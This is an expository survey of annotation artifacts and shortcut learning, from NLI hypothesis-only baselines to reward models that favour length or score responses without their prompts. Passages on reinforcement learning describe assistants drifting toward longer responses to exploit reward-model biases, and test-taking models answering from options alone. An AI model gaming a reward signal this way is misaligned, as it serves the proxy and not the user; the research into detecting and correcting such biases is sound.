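# Shortcuts and annotation artifacts in language datasets, and whether helpfulness judgements are less exposed to them than preference labels

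## Labels, shortcuts and the two kinds of judgement

Language models learn many tasks from examples that people have labelled. Sometimes a surface cue in the examples, such as a particular word or the number of words, predicts the label by itself. A model can then score well without the ability the examples were supposed to test. This is well documented in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it or is neutral to it. It can also happen with the human judgements that developers use to train chat assistants. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, a model trained on their choices may learn to value length. Some developers ask raters which answer they prefer, others ask how helpful an answer is, and it is not obvious how much the choice of question matters.

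The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) shows how such cues arise. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reprints a typical result. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

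Someone who never sees the premise can still guess the labels fairly well. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly will often add "not". A worker who needs a sentence that might be true can add a purpose that no caption would settle, such as providing for a family. A worker who needs a true sentence can safely make the details vaguer, so that a woman and two men become "at least three people". Gururangan and colleagues found these habits across the dataset. Generic words like "animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment, while "nobody", "no" and "cat" go with contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and some puppies running "to catch a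 stick".

An annotation artifact is a pattern like this one, which arises from how people wrote, collected or labelled a dataset and predicts the label without the ability being tested. The problem is that "not" appears often under one label and rarely under the others, so no single item can contain an artifact, and none of the bamboo hypotheses is wrong. Researchers usually look for artifacts with a partial-input baseline, a model that has to predict the label with part of the input hidden. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) hid the premise and still did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

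Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule, learned by a model, that works on data resembling the training data but fails when the data change. In their toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always have stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned a rule about positions. The same layout does not lead every model to this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have learned it from the same pictures. So an artifact in a dataset of human feedback does not prove that a model trained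 on it uses the artifact, and high accuracy on more data of the same kind does not prove that the model ignores it.

Researchers disagree about how strict to be about such cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in complex language tasks every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single simple feature should carry information about the label. If NLI is one, the word "not" alone should not change the odds of the three labels.

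Poliak and colleagues call the SNLI hypotheses elicited data because workers wrote them to fit a given label. In judged data, workers label text that already exists. Feedback on assistants is mostly judged data, which avoids the clues people leave when they write to fit a label, since nobody adds a "not" to a response to make it lose. Surface cues can still predict the label in two other ways. Raters may rely on a cue when they judge. Or the responses may come from two models, and the better one may also write longer responses, so that length predicts the label even if no rater cared about it.

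### From a label to a reward

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the basic unit of feedback as a prompt, a pair of responses from a model, and a crowd worker's label on the response that seems more helpful or, in a separate task, more harmless. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. At that stage, the reward model's scores replace human judgements, and they also reflect whatever habits of the raters the model has learned.

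Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry formula. It turns the scores r(a) and r(b) of two responses into a probability that a rater will choose a:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If r(a) is 2 and r(b) is 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater picks a is about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked a and 1.31 if the rater picked b, so the less likely choice changes the scores more. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and a Bradley-Terry score therefore means little apart from the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

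The alternative is regression, in which a rater gives each response a number, say from 0 to 4, and the reward model learns to predict that number by minimising the squared error. The model's scores can therefore be read on the same scale as the ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained both types of model on the same prompts and responses. The regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, while the scores from the best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

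Under either method, a model can lower its penalty by using any feature that predicts the label. Suppose that the longer response won 60% of the comparisons in some dataset. A reward model that ignored the content and always gave the longer response a lead of 0.41 would reduce the average penalty from 0.693, the value when both responses get equal scores, to 0.673. The gain is small, but length is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards longer responses on every prompt, including those where a short answer is better. A regression model has the same incentive if longer responses get higher ratings on average. If helpfulness ratings do contain fewer cues, the main reason must be how people rate, since the training method offers little protection.

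### Four labels under two names

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a bug in some JavaScript code, and the assistant produces two responses. A preference label records which one a rater thinks is better overall, with no criterion named. A helpfulness comparison records which one the rater thinks is more helpful, and a helpfulness rating scores a single response on a scale with written definitions for each level of helpfulness. All three record what the rater thought on reading the responses. Realised helpfulness is whether a response actually improved the user's result, measured afterwards, in this case by whether the code fixed the bug.

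Those judgements differ in two respects at once.

| | Responses compared | Responses scored singly |
|---|---|---|
| **No criterion named** | Preference label | Overall quality score |
| **Helpfulness named** | Helpfulness comparison | Helpfulness rating |

Preference labels and helpfulness ratings are in opposite corners of this table, so they differ in both criterion and scoring method. If the ratings turn out to depend less on length, the reason could be the criterion or the fact that responses were scored one at a time. To separate the two, a study has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

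Dataset names make this harder. The best-known collection of "preference data" is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the dataset, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024). But Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

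The raters who produced preference labels for Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had fuller guidance than that. They had to prioritise instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. When the prompt didn't ask for a particular format, they were told to favour the better-formatted response. So if their labels track bullet points and tables, the raters were following instructions.

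This matters for the idea of a distractor feature, a property such as length or a confident tone that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but may sway the judgement. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, give a formal version. Take a prompt x, a response y and a criterion p, and let y_f be the same response with feature f added in a way that leaves its quality under p unchanged. An evaluator R is distracted if

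R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

The definition of a shortcut requires a criterion, p. When nobody has named one, there is no basis for calling length irrelevant, and a rater who prefers long answers is expressing a taste rather than making a mistake. Part of the apparent advantage of helpfulness labels may be only that they name a criterion, which lets researchers count some judgements as errors.

### Grounds for expecting a difference, and for doubting it

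The case for helpfulness labels starts with their written criterion. In *HelpSteer*, a dataset of single responses rated from 0 to 4, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier datasets didn't specify what makes one response more helpful than another, so models could learn that longer is better. Their scale defines each level by what the user wanted. A 0 means the response "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted", and a 4 means it was fully in the spirit of the request. To apply these definitions, a rater must at least consult the prompt.

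There is some evidence that people judge a response differently when they rate it than when they rank it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had separate groups rank and rate the same responses and explain their judgements. In one case the rankers preferred a dense response to one they found dull, while the raters gave the dense one a much lower score because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions. This is only one example, and since the groups were made up of different people, some of the disagreement may be personal.

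Ties are another reason preference labels may be more exposed to shortcuts. When two responses are equally good and the rater must choose one, something other than quality decides the choice, and a distractor feature is an obvious candidate. Raters who score each response separately can avoid this by giving both the same score. Tripathi and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the judges compared the responses and could declare a tie, they did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When they scored each response from 1 to 7, they gave identical scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. However, the judges were language models, and a coarse scale also produces ties between responses that do differ, particularly near the top, where both have met every requirement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not allow ties because they wanted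 people to look harder at small differences.

Developers can also discard doubtful comparisons. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strong a preference was, and Bai and colleagues left out every comparison at the weakest setting. That removes many near-ties from training, along with any evidence that a difference between the responses, such as length, didn't matter. Helpfulness scores keep this evidence when, for example, a long and a short response both score 3.

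The main reason to doubt that helpfulness judgements are less exposed to shortcuts is that helpfulness is hard to observe. A rater knows which response she likes, but she has to predict whether it would help the person who asked, and to do that properly she would have to run the code or look up the facts. If she does neither, she has to infer helpfulness from how thorough, fluent and confident the response seems. Asking her to judge helpfulness could then make the problem worse, because it replaces a question she can answer with one she has to guess at.

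HH-RLHF gives this worry some support. The instructions to workers, which the GitHub user jareddk posted in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, warned that the AI might make up information and website addresses, asked workers to check if they could, and added that "lying isn't helpful". Yet Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses containing links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The resulting reward models had a similar weakness, scoring a fluent but subtly inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. That example is weaker evidence, because researchers wrote both replies by hand and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models.

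Single scoring has its own drawback. A rater who sees only one response can't compare it with another and notice a contradiction, which would show that at least one of them is wrong.

These arguments lead to different predictions. If the forced choice makes raters rely on surface cues, scoring responses singly should help even when the criterion stays the same. If the missing criterion is the cause, adding the word "helpful" to a comparison should be enough. But if raters mostly cannot tell what will help, neither change will do much, and surface cues should lose their influence only on tasks where the rater can try the answer out.

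## Classifiers that see only half the input

To build their hypothesis-only baseline, Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a neural network that did about as well on SNLI as the best systems of the time, and removed the part that reads the premise. The remaining model turns a hypothesis into a vector and predicts a label from it. They trained a separate copy on each of ten NLI datasets and compared its accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy from giving every item the most common label. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so its majority baseline is 34.3%.

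Two of the ten datasets are elicited and five are judged. The other three are recast, meaning that a program turned data from another language task into premises and hypotheses. DPR, for example, began as a test of what pronouns refer to. The premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" comes with two hypotheses, one in which the dogs are obedient and one in which the people are.

| Dataset | Construction | Labelled pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
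|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
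| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model doubled the majority baseline. On SPR, where the question is whether someone or something in a sentence has a property such as being aware of an event, it also beat the best published result of 80.6%.

The largest relative gains are on the two elicited datasets. Gains were much smaller on the judged datasets, which feedback on assistants should resemble more because it is mostly judged too. Still, the hypothesis alone helps to predict the label in two of the five judged datasets, and one of these, JOCI, is a lot like a set of helpfulness ratings. Automatic systems generated JOCI's hypotheses, and workers rated how likely each one was, given its premise, on a five-point scale from impossible to very likely. Poliak and colleagues converted these ratings to the usual three labels, and the hypothesis alone still added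 5 points of accuracy. Some of this gain may come from general knowledge, since the hypothesis "The flooring is a horizontal surface" is likely to be true after almost any premise.

Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by construction method. Size separates the datasets better, since the four with no gain are the four smallest. Those four have at most 10,000 pairs each, while the smallest dataset with a gain has 25,000. If size made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 210.

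On all four, the model gave every item the majority label. That could mean the hypotheses contain no cues, or the model had too few examples to learn any. The DPR result is nearly worthless as evidence that the dataset is clean. Anyone who knows about dogs can choose between the two hypotheses without the premise, yet the model was right only half the time, as was the best published system. The SICK result is doubtful too. Gururangan and colleagues cite Lai and Hockenmaier's finding that features such as negation and shared words predict SICK's labels well, and negation at least should be visible in the hypothesis.

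### Give-away words and other cues

To find out what the model was using, Poliak and colleagues counted words. For a word w and a label l, they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The word "sleeping" occurs 108 times in the SNLI hypotheses counted, and about 95 of these are in contradictions, so p(contradiction | sleeping) is 0.88. A word with no connection to the label would score about 0.33. Most SNLI premises describe people doing something, and a quick way to contradict them is to say that the people are sleeping. "Asleep" and "sleeps" score even higher. The common words in MPE are much closer to an even split. "Sitting" is the most frequent word on its list for contradiction and scores only 0.51. This makes the null result for MPE more believable than the one for SICK.

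The statistic is unreliable for rare words. "Opposing" has a perfect score of 1.00 for entailment in SNLI, but it occurs only five times. With three equally likely labels, a word that occurs five times and is unrelated to the label has a 1 in 81 chance of appearing under the same label every time, so about a dozen in a thousand such words would get a perfect score by chance. Gardner and colleagues later proposed a statistical test that accounts for this.

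Some of the cues were grammatical errors. A program made the FN+ hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the hypotheses by hand. Among the entailed ones, 88% of those the model labelled correctly were grammatical, against 68% of those it got wrong. Among the others, the figures were 20% and 38%. The model had apparently learned to treat broken grammar as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow. These errors came from the program, not from people writing to fit a label, and the responses in feedback datasets also come from programs.

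On SPR, the hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Both judgements require only some knowledge of what experts and campaigns are. Poliak and colleagues put this in a separate category from the other biases, because such knowledge is part of understanding language. Similarly, a rater can see that a garbled response is unhelpful without reading the prompt, so a reward model that scores responses without their prompts may be partly right for good reasons.

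### Related findings from 2017 to 2020

Gururangan and colleagues published the same result for SNLI and MultiNLI in the same year, using a simpler classifier, fastText. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words from the hypothesis, and reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI. These scores are close to the neural network's, so most of the cues must be simple.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" items, which fastText got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong, and tested three full NLI models on both. The best of these, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Artifacts may not explain the whole gap, though, because an item that misleads fastText may also be difficult for other reasons. DIIN must also have used more than fastText's cues, since a model that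 used only those would have scored close to zero on the hard items.

Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across labels instead.

A year earlier, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, had found similar cues in a test of story understanding. Crowd workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote one sensible ending and one wrong ending. Because the same person wrote both, differences between writers could not reveal which ending was right. A linear classifier that never saw the story still chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, using only length, short word sequences and short character sequences. The dataset's creators had tried nine simple baselines,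 which all scored close to chance. The instruction to write a wrong ending led people to write slightly shorter endings with more negative words, such as "hates".

When the same classifier judged endings one at a time, it was right only 64.5% of the time. Chance is 50% for single endings and for pairs. A weak cue predicts more in a pair because the classifier only has to find which text has more of it. So a partial-input baseline may score higher on preference comparisons than on single ratings, even if the raters relied on the cue equally in both.

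In reading comprehension, a model answers questions about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on data with either the questions or the passages scrambled. The effect varied widely between datasets. On the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a word missing from a story, one network predicted missing verbs slightly better without the preceding story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On SQuAD, a large set of questions about short paragraphs, the score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be unusually well made.

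Fact-checking is the most instructive of these cases because the labels came from a separate judging step. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did not settle it. The claims still contained cues to their labels. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that classifiers given only the claim could compete with leading systems that also had the evidence, and that models trained on FEVER did much worse on a test set without the cues. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the language model RoBERTa reached 61.5% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with 88.9% with the evidence and about 33% by chance. Having someone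 else assign the label therefore does not remove the cues. If people tend to use certain words when they make a true sentence false, an honest judge will mark those sentences as false, and the words will predict the label.

### Data written by language models

All these datasets predate chat assistants, and people wrote much of the text. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b the instructions written for SNLI's human workers and had each model write hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI premises. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model, reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on a comparable set of human hypotheses.

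The models repeated themselves far more than people do. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Some of the words that gave away the label, such as "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, came from the prompt. A classifier trained on human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones (72%), so GPT-4 seems to have produced many of the same patterns as the crowd workers, and more consistently.

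Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so the labels were not the problem. Someone checking item by item would have concluded that the GPT-4 data was slightly better than the original.

Feedback data could have the same problem if a developer prompted a model to write one good response and one bad one. Those pairs would be elicited data, and the GPT-4 results suggest they would be full of cues.

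Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, since someone has to write the wrong options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects with four options per question (chance is 25%), and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options (chance is 10%). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to spot. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the researchers found the same pattern when they compared GPQA, whose makers took steps against such cues, with a larger successor made with the help of language models.

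### Cues that a partial-input baseline misses

A low partial-input score can result from a weak classifier, as with DPR, or from a cue that is visible only in the two parts together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates the second case with two doctored versions of SNLI. The first version contains three copies of every item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model that also gets the premise can read the answer from it.

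A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so in the second version they hid one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F. Other code words in the premise follow different rules, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. Both baselines fail on this dataset, but a model with the full input can score 100% without understanding a sentence.

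Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the SNLI hypothesis and just one word of the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model probably chose the correct label, contradiction, because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

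Gururangan and colleagues report a stronger cue of this kind, although they don't present it as one. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, probably because workers made them by deleting words. This is true of only 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this overlap, but if the labels are balanced, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will be right about 96% of the time in those cases.

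Feedback data also have cues like this. Whether a response is the longer of two depends on both, so a classifier that scores one response at a time can use this cue only indirectly. A classifier that doesn't see the prompt can't tell whether a response repeats the user's words.

Cleaning a dataset with one baseline in mind is also risky. In the HellaSwag test, models choose the most likely continuation of a text, but they could often do so from the continuations alone. Other researchers therefore selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models do worse when prompted with only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering had removed cues that a prompted model would use but left others that a model could learn through training. Kaushik and Lipton's favourable verdict on SQuAD may have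 a similar weakness. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 98.5% for a question-only model on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds unanswerable questions. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the newer model had also learned from far more text.

### Whether full-input models use the cues

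Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) object in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that what a hypothesis-only model learns is weak evidence of what a separate, ordinary NLI model learns. They compare the situation to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if they can't see the relevant context, but may still learn to do the task properly if they can see everything.

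To test this, they picked SNLI items that simple models had answered correctly and rewrote the premises by hand so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has the girl walking an ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it through the Sahara, so a contradiction becomes an entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, gave the new label for about 73% of the 300 edited items, and it did about as well on another 300 items from a related dataset.

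The paper's title is still too strong. When the edit turned a neutral item into an entailed one, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. Workers typically added details to neutral hypotheses, and the model may have kept treating those details as a sign of "neutral" even after the new premise had confirmed them.

Elazar and colleagues tested many more models and datasets with a method that takes less work. They replaced each premise with one from a random other item, which nearly always makes "neutral" the correct answer, and counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. For models trained on MultiNLI, the range was 47% to 82%, so some of them kept their answer about half the time with an unrelated premise. But models trained on SQuAD 2.0 passed a similar test almost perfectly,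 even though the question alone predicts the answers in that dataset very well.

The same test gave a worrying result for GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt. It changed its answer on 92.9% of the MultiNLI items with no examples but only 62.0% with nine, although its accuracy on the normal test had gone up. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the dataset, which would make the result harder to interpret. Even a model that only looks for shared words would pass their test, because two random sentences rarely share many.

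Researchers have begun to apply this distinction to AI judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that are asked to identify where an AI agent went wrong. It uses partial-input baselines to find cues in the records of the agents' work, then moves a cue without moving the error to test whether the judge's answer changes when the cue moves.

Recent language models complicate matters further, because they can sometimes work out the missing half. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers also read samples of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of it was guesswork, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number,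 but often the model tried to guess the question and then answered it. In these cases on ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed three standard checks.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition, counting an item as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question wrongly. For TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The 6% may be too low, because they also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that has memorised a question does not need to infer it. Across twelve benchmarks, removing the items with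 shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

An assistant's response usually reveals even more about the missing input. If it begins by explaining why a JavaScript loop never ends, the user's question is easy to guess. A model that predicts the helpfulness rating without the prompt may therefore be evaluating how well the response answers the question, rather than its style.

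## Reward models that score a response without its prompt

For a reward model, the prompt corresponds to the premise and the response to the hypothesis, so a reward model that saw only responses would be the counterpart of a hypothesis-only baseline. A prompt-only baseline could not favour either response in a comparison, because both answer the same prompt. Anything that predicts the choice must be in the responses or in how well they fit the prompt.

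Ordinary training does little to make a reward model check whether a response fits its prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. A model can therefore lower its training loss by learning which response in each pair was preferred, without using the prompt.

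They looked for this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with high benchmark scores. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and computed the gap between the two responses' scores, first with the original prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same data. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The model had trained on these pairs, so it may have memorised the winners. The gap could also have stayed constant because the new prompt lowered both scores by the same amount. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) paired responses with random prompts, and the scores of five of the six reward models in their main analysis fell by more than three standard deviations. So a reward model may score two off-topic responses much lower and still rank them as before.

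### Splitting a reward in two

Mao and colleagues divide the reward for a response y to a prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = r1(x, y) + r2(y)

Here r2 is the prompt-free reward, which is the same whatever the prompt, and r1 is the prompt-related reward. Averaging a response's score over many prompts can give a misleading r2, because a few extreme scores can distort the average. In the paper's example, response A scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the others, while response B scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B scores higher on 99.9% of the prompts.

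They therefore work with choices instead of scores. If Δr(x) is the gap between two responses under prompt x, the prompt-free gap Δr2 is the number for which

average over x of sigmoid(Δr(x) − Δr2) = 1/2

Once the prompt-free gap, Δr2, is subtracted, the remaining gap should on average favour neither response. If only two equally likely prompts could have led to these responses, and the reward gaps under them are 3 and 1, then Δr2 is 2, because subtracting it leaves 1 and −1, and sigmoid(1) and sigmoid(−1) average one half. If the gaps were 3 and −3, Δr2 would be 0, and the preference would depend entirely on the prompt.

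A large prompt-free reward doesn't prove that a model ignores prompts, because the average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses, and responses can reveal their prompt. If both responses explain why a particular JavaScript loop never ends, nearly all the weight falls on prompts about that loop. The difference in reward between the responses hardly varies across those prompts, so almost all of it counts as prompt-free, even if the model used the user's question to score every line.

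During training, Mao and colleagues postpone the pairs with a large prompt-free gap and update the model on the rest. These include pairs in which the prompt-free part of the reward favours the losing response, so training on them works against the bias.

The first test used a dataset with a known bias, built from SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit replies, so that the longer reply won 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap of a small Llama model soon followed length. The model averaged 50.6%, about the same as guessing, on RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models pick the better of two responses. The new method raised this to 55.8%, but both versions did much worse than guessing on the benchmark's hard chat questions (29.8% and 31.1%).

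Mao and colleagues built a second toy dataset in which a model could not predict the label from the replies alone. They took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the opposite label and one extra sentence in the prompt. This sentence was a request for a response "as short as possible" if the longer reply had won, and for one as long as possible otherwise. Ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for the original data without the copies. The new method recovered nearly all of the loss, reaching 51.6%.

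On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a Mistral model of similar size. These gains don't prove that prompt-free reward was the problem, because pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap are often pairs the model still gets wrong, and concentrating on those might help by itself. Mao and colleagues also warn that real rewards may not be a simple sum of prompt-free and prompt-related parts, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

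### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, change the training data instead. In their causal model, a preference label depends on how well each response answers the prompt. It may also depend on artifacts, which are properties of the responses alone, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. If the better responses always have the artifact, we can't tell from ordinary comparisons which of the two the raters cared about.

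To separate them, Liu and colleagues add four responses to each prompt's original two, taking the winner and the loser from each of two other prompts. This makes 14 new pairs. Eight are mixed pairs, in which only one response was written for the prompt. That response is labelled the winner, even if it lost the original comparison. In the other six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie. Every response also appears under two other prompts, so over the full set it wins four mixed pairs and loses four. Length and bold text therefore can't predict the winner of those pairs.

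With this data, the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it rose from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench. The effect was larger when Liu and colleagues used each reward model to train an assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, RRM scored halfway between ordinary training and their own method, with 77% on RewardBench for the Llama model.

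Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that the borrowed pairs remove any influence of artifacts on the label. A model could learn to check which responses are on topic and, if both are, to choose the longer one. That rule would fit all the borrowed pairs and still rely on length in the original ones, which are the only pairs that resemble normal use. It is harder to learn than a simple preference for length, which may be why the method still helps.

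Checking the topic is also the easiest part of reading a prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a harder test in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, presented at ICLR 2024. The test uses contrast instructions, which are pairs of similarly worded prompts that need different responses. A reward model should score each response higher with its own prompt than with the other. Reward models at the time did far worse than people.

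Reward models still have difficulty when the replacement prompt is similar to the original. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the helpfulness score from ArmoRM, one of their six models, by 3.7 standard deviations, but replacing it with a sub-question of the original lowered the score by only 1.0. In 27% of the sub-question cases, the response did not score higher with its original prompt.

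### Removing a question and swapping it

Removing the prompt affects mathematical reward models very differently from replacing it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that estimate whether a solution is correct. These models are trained on labels that record correctness rather than a rater's taste. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one.

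| Input to the reward model | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 24.8% |
| Question and solutions | 35.2% |
| Solutions only | 32.2% |
| Solutions with a question from another problem | 24.0% |

The reward model still produced about 70% of the improvement without the question, but none with the wrong question. The pattern was weaker when a stronger Qwen model wrote 16 solutions, because selection added only 2 to 3 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by at most 0.4 points, while using the wrong question reduced it by 1.1 points with one reward model and 2.7 with another.

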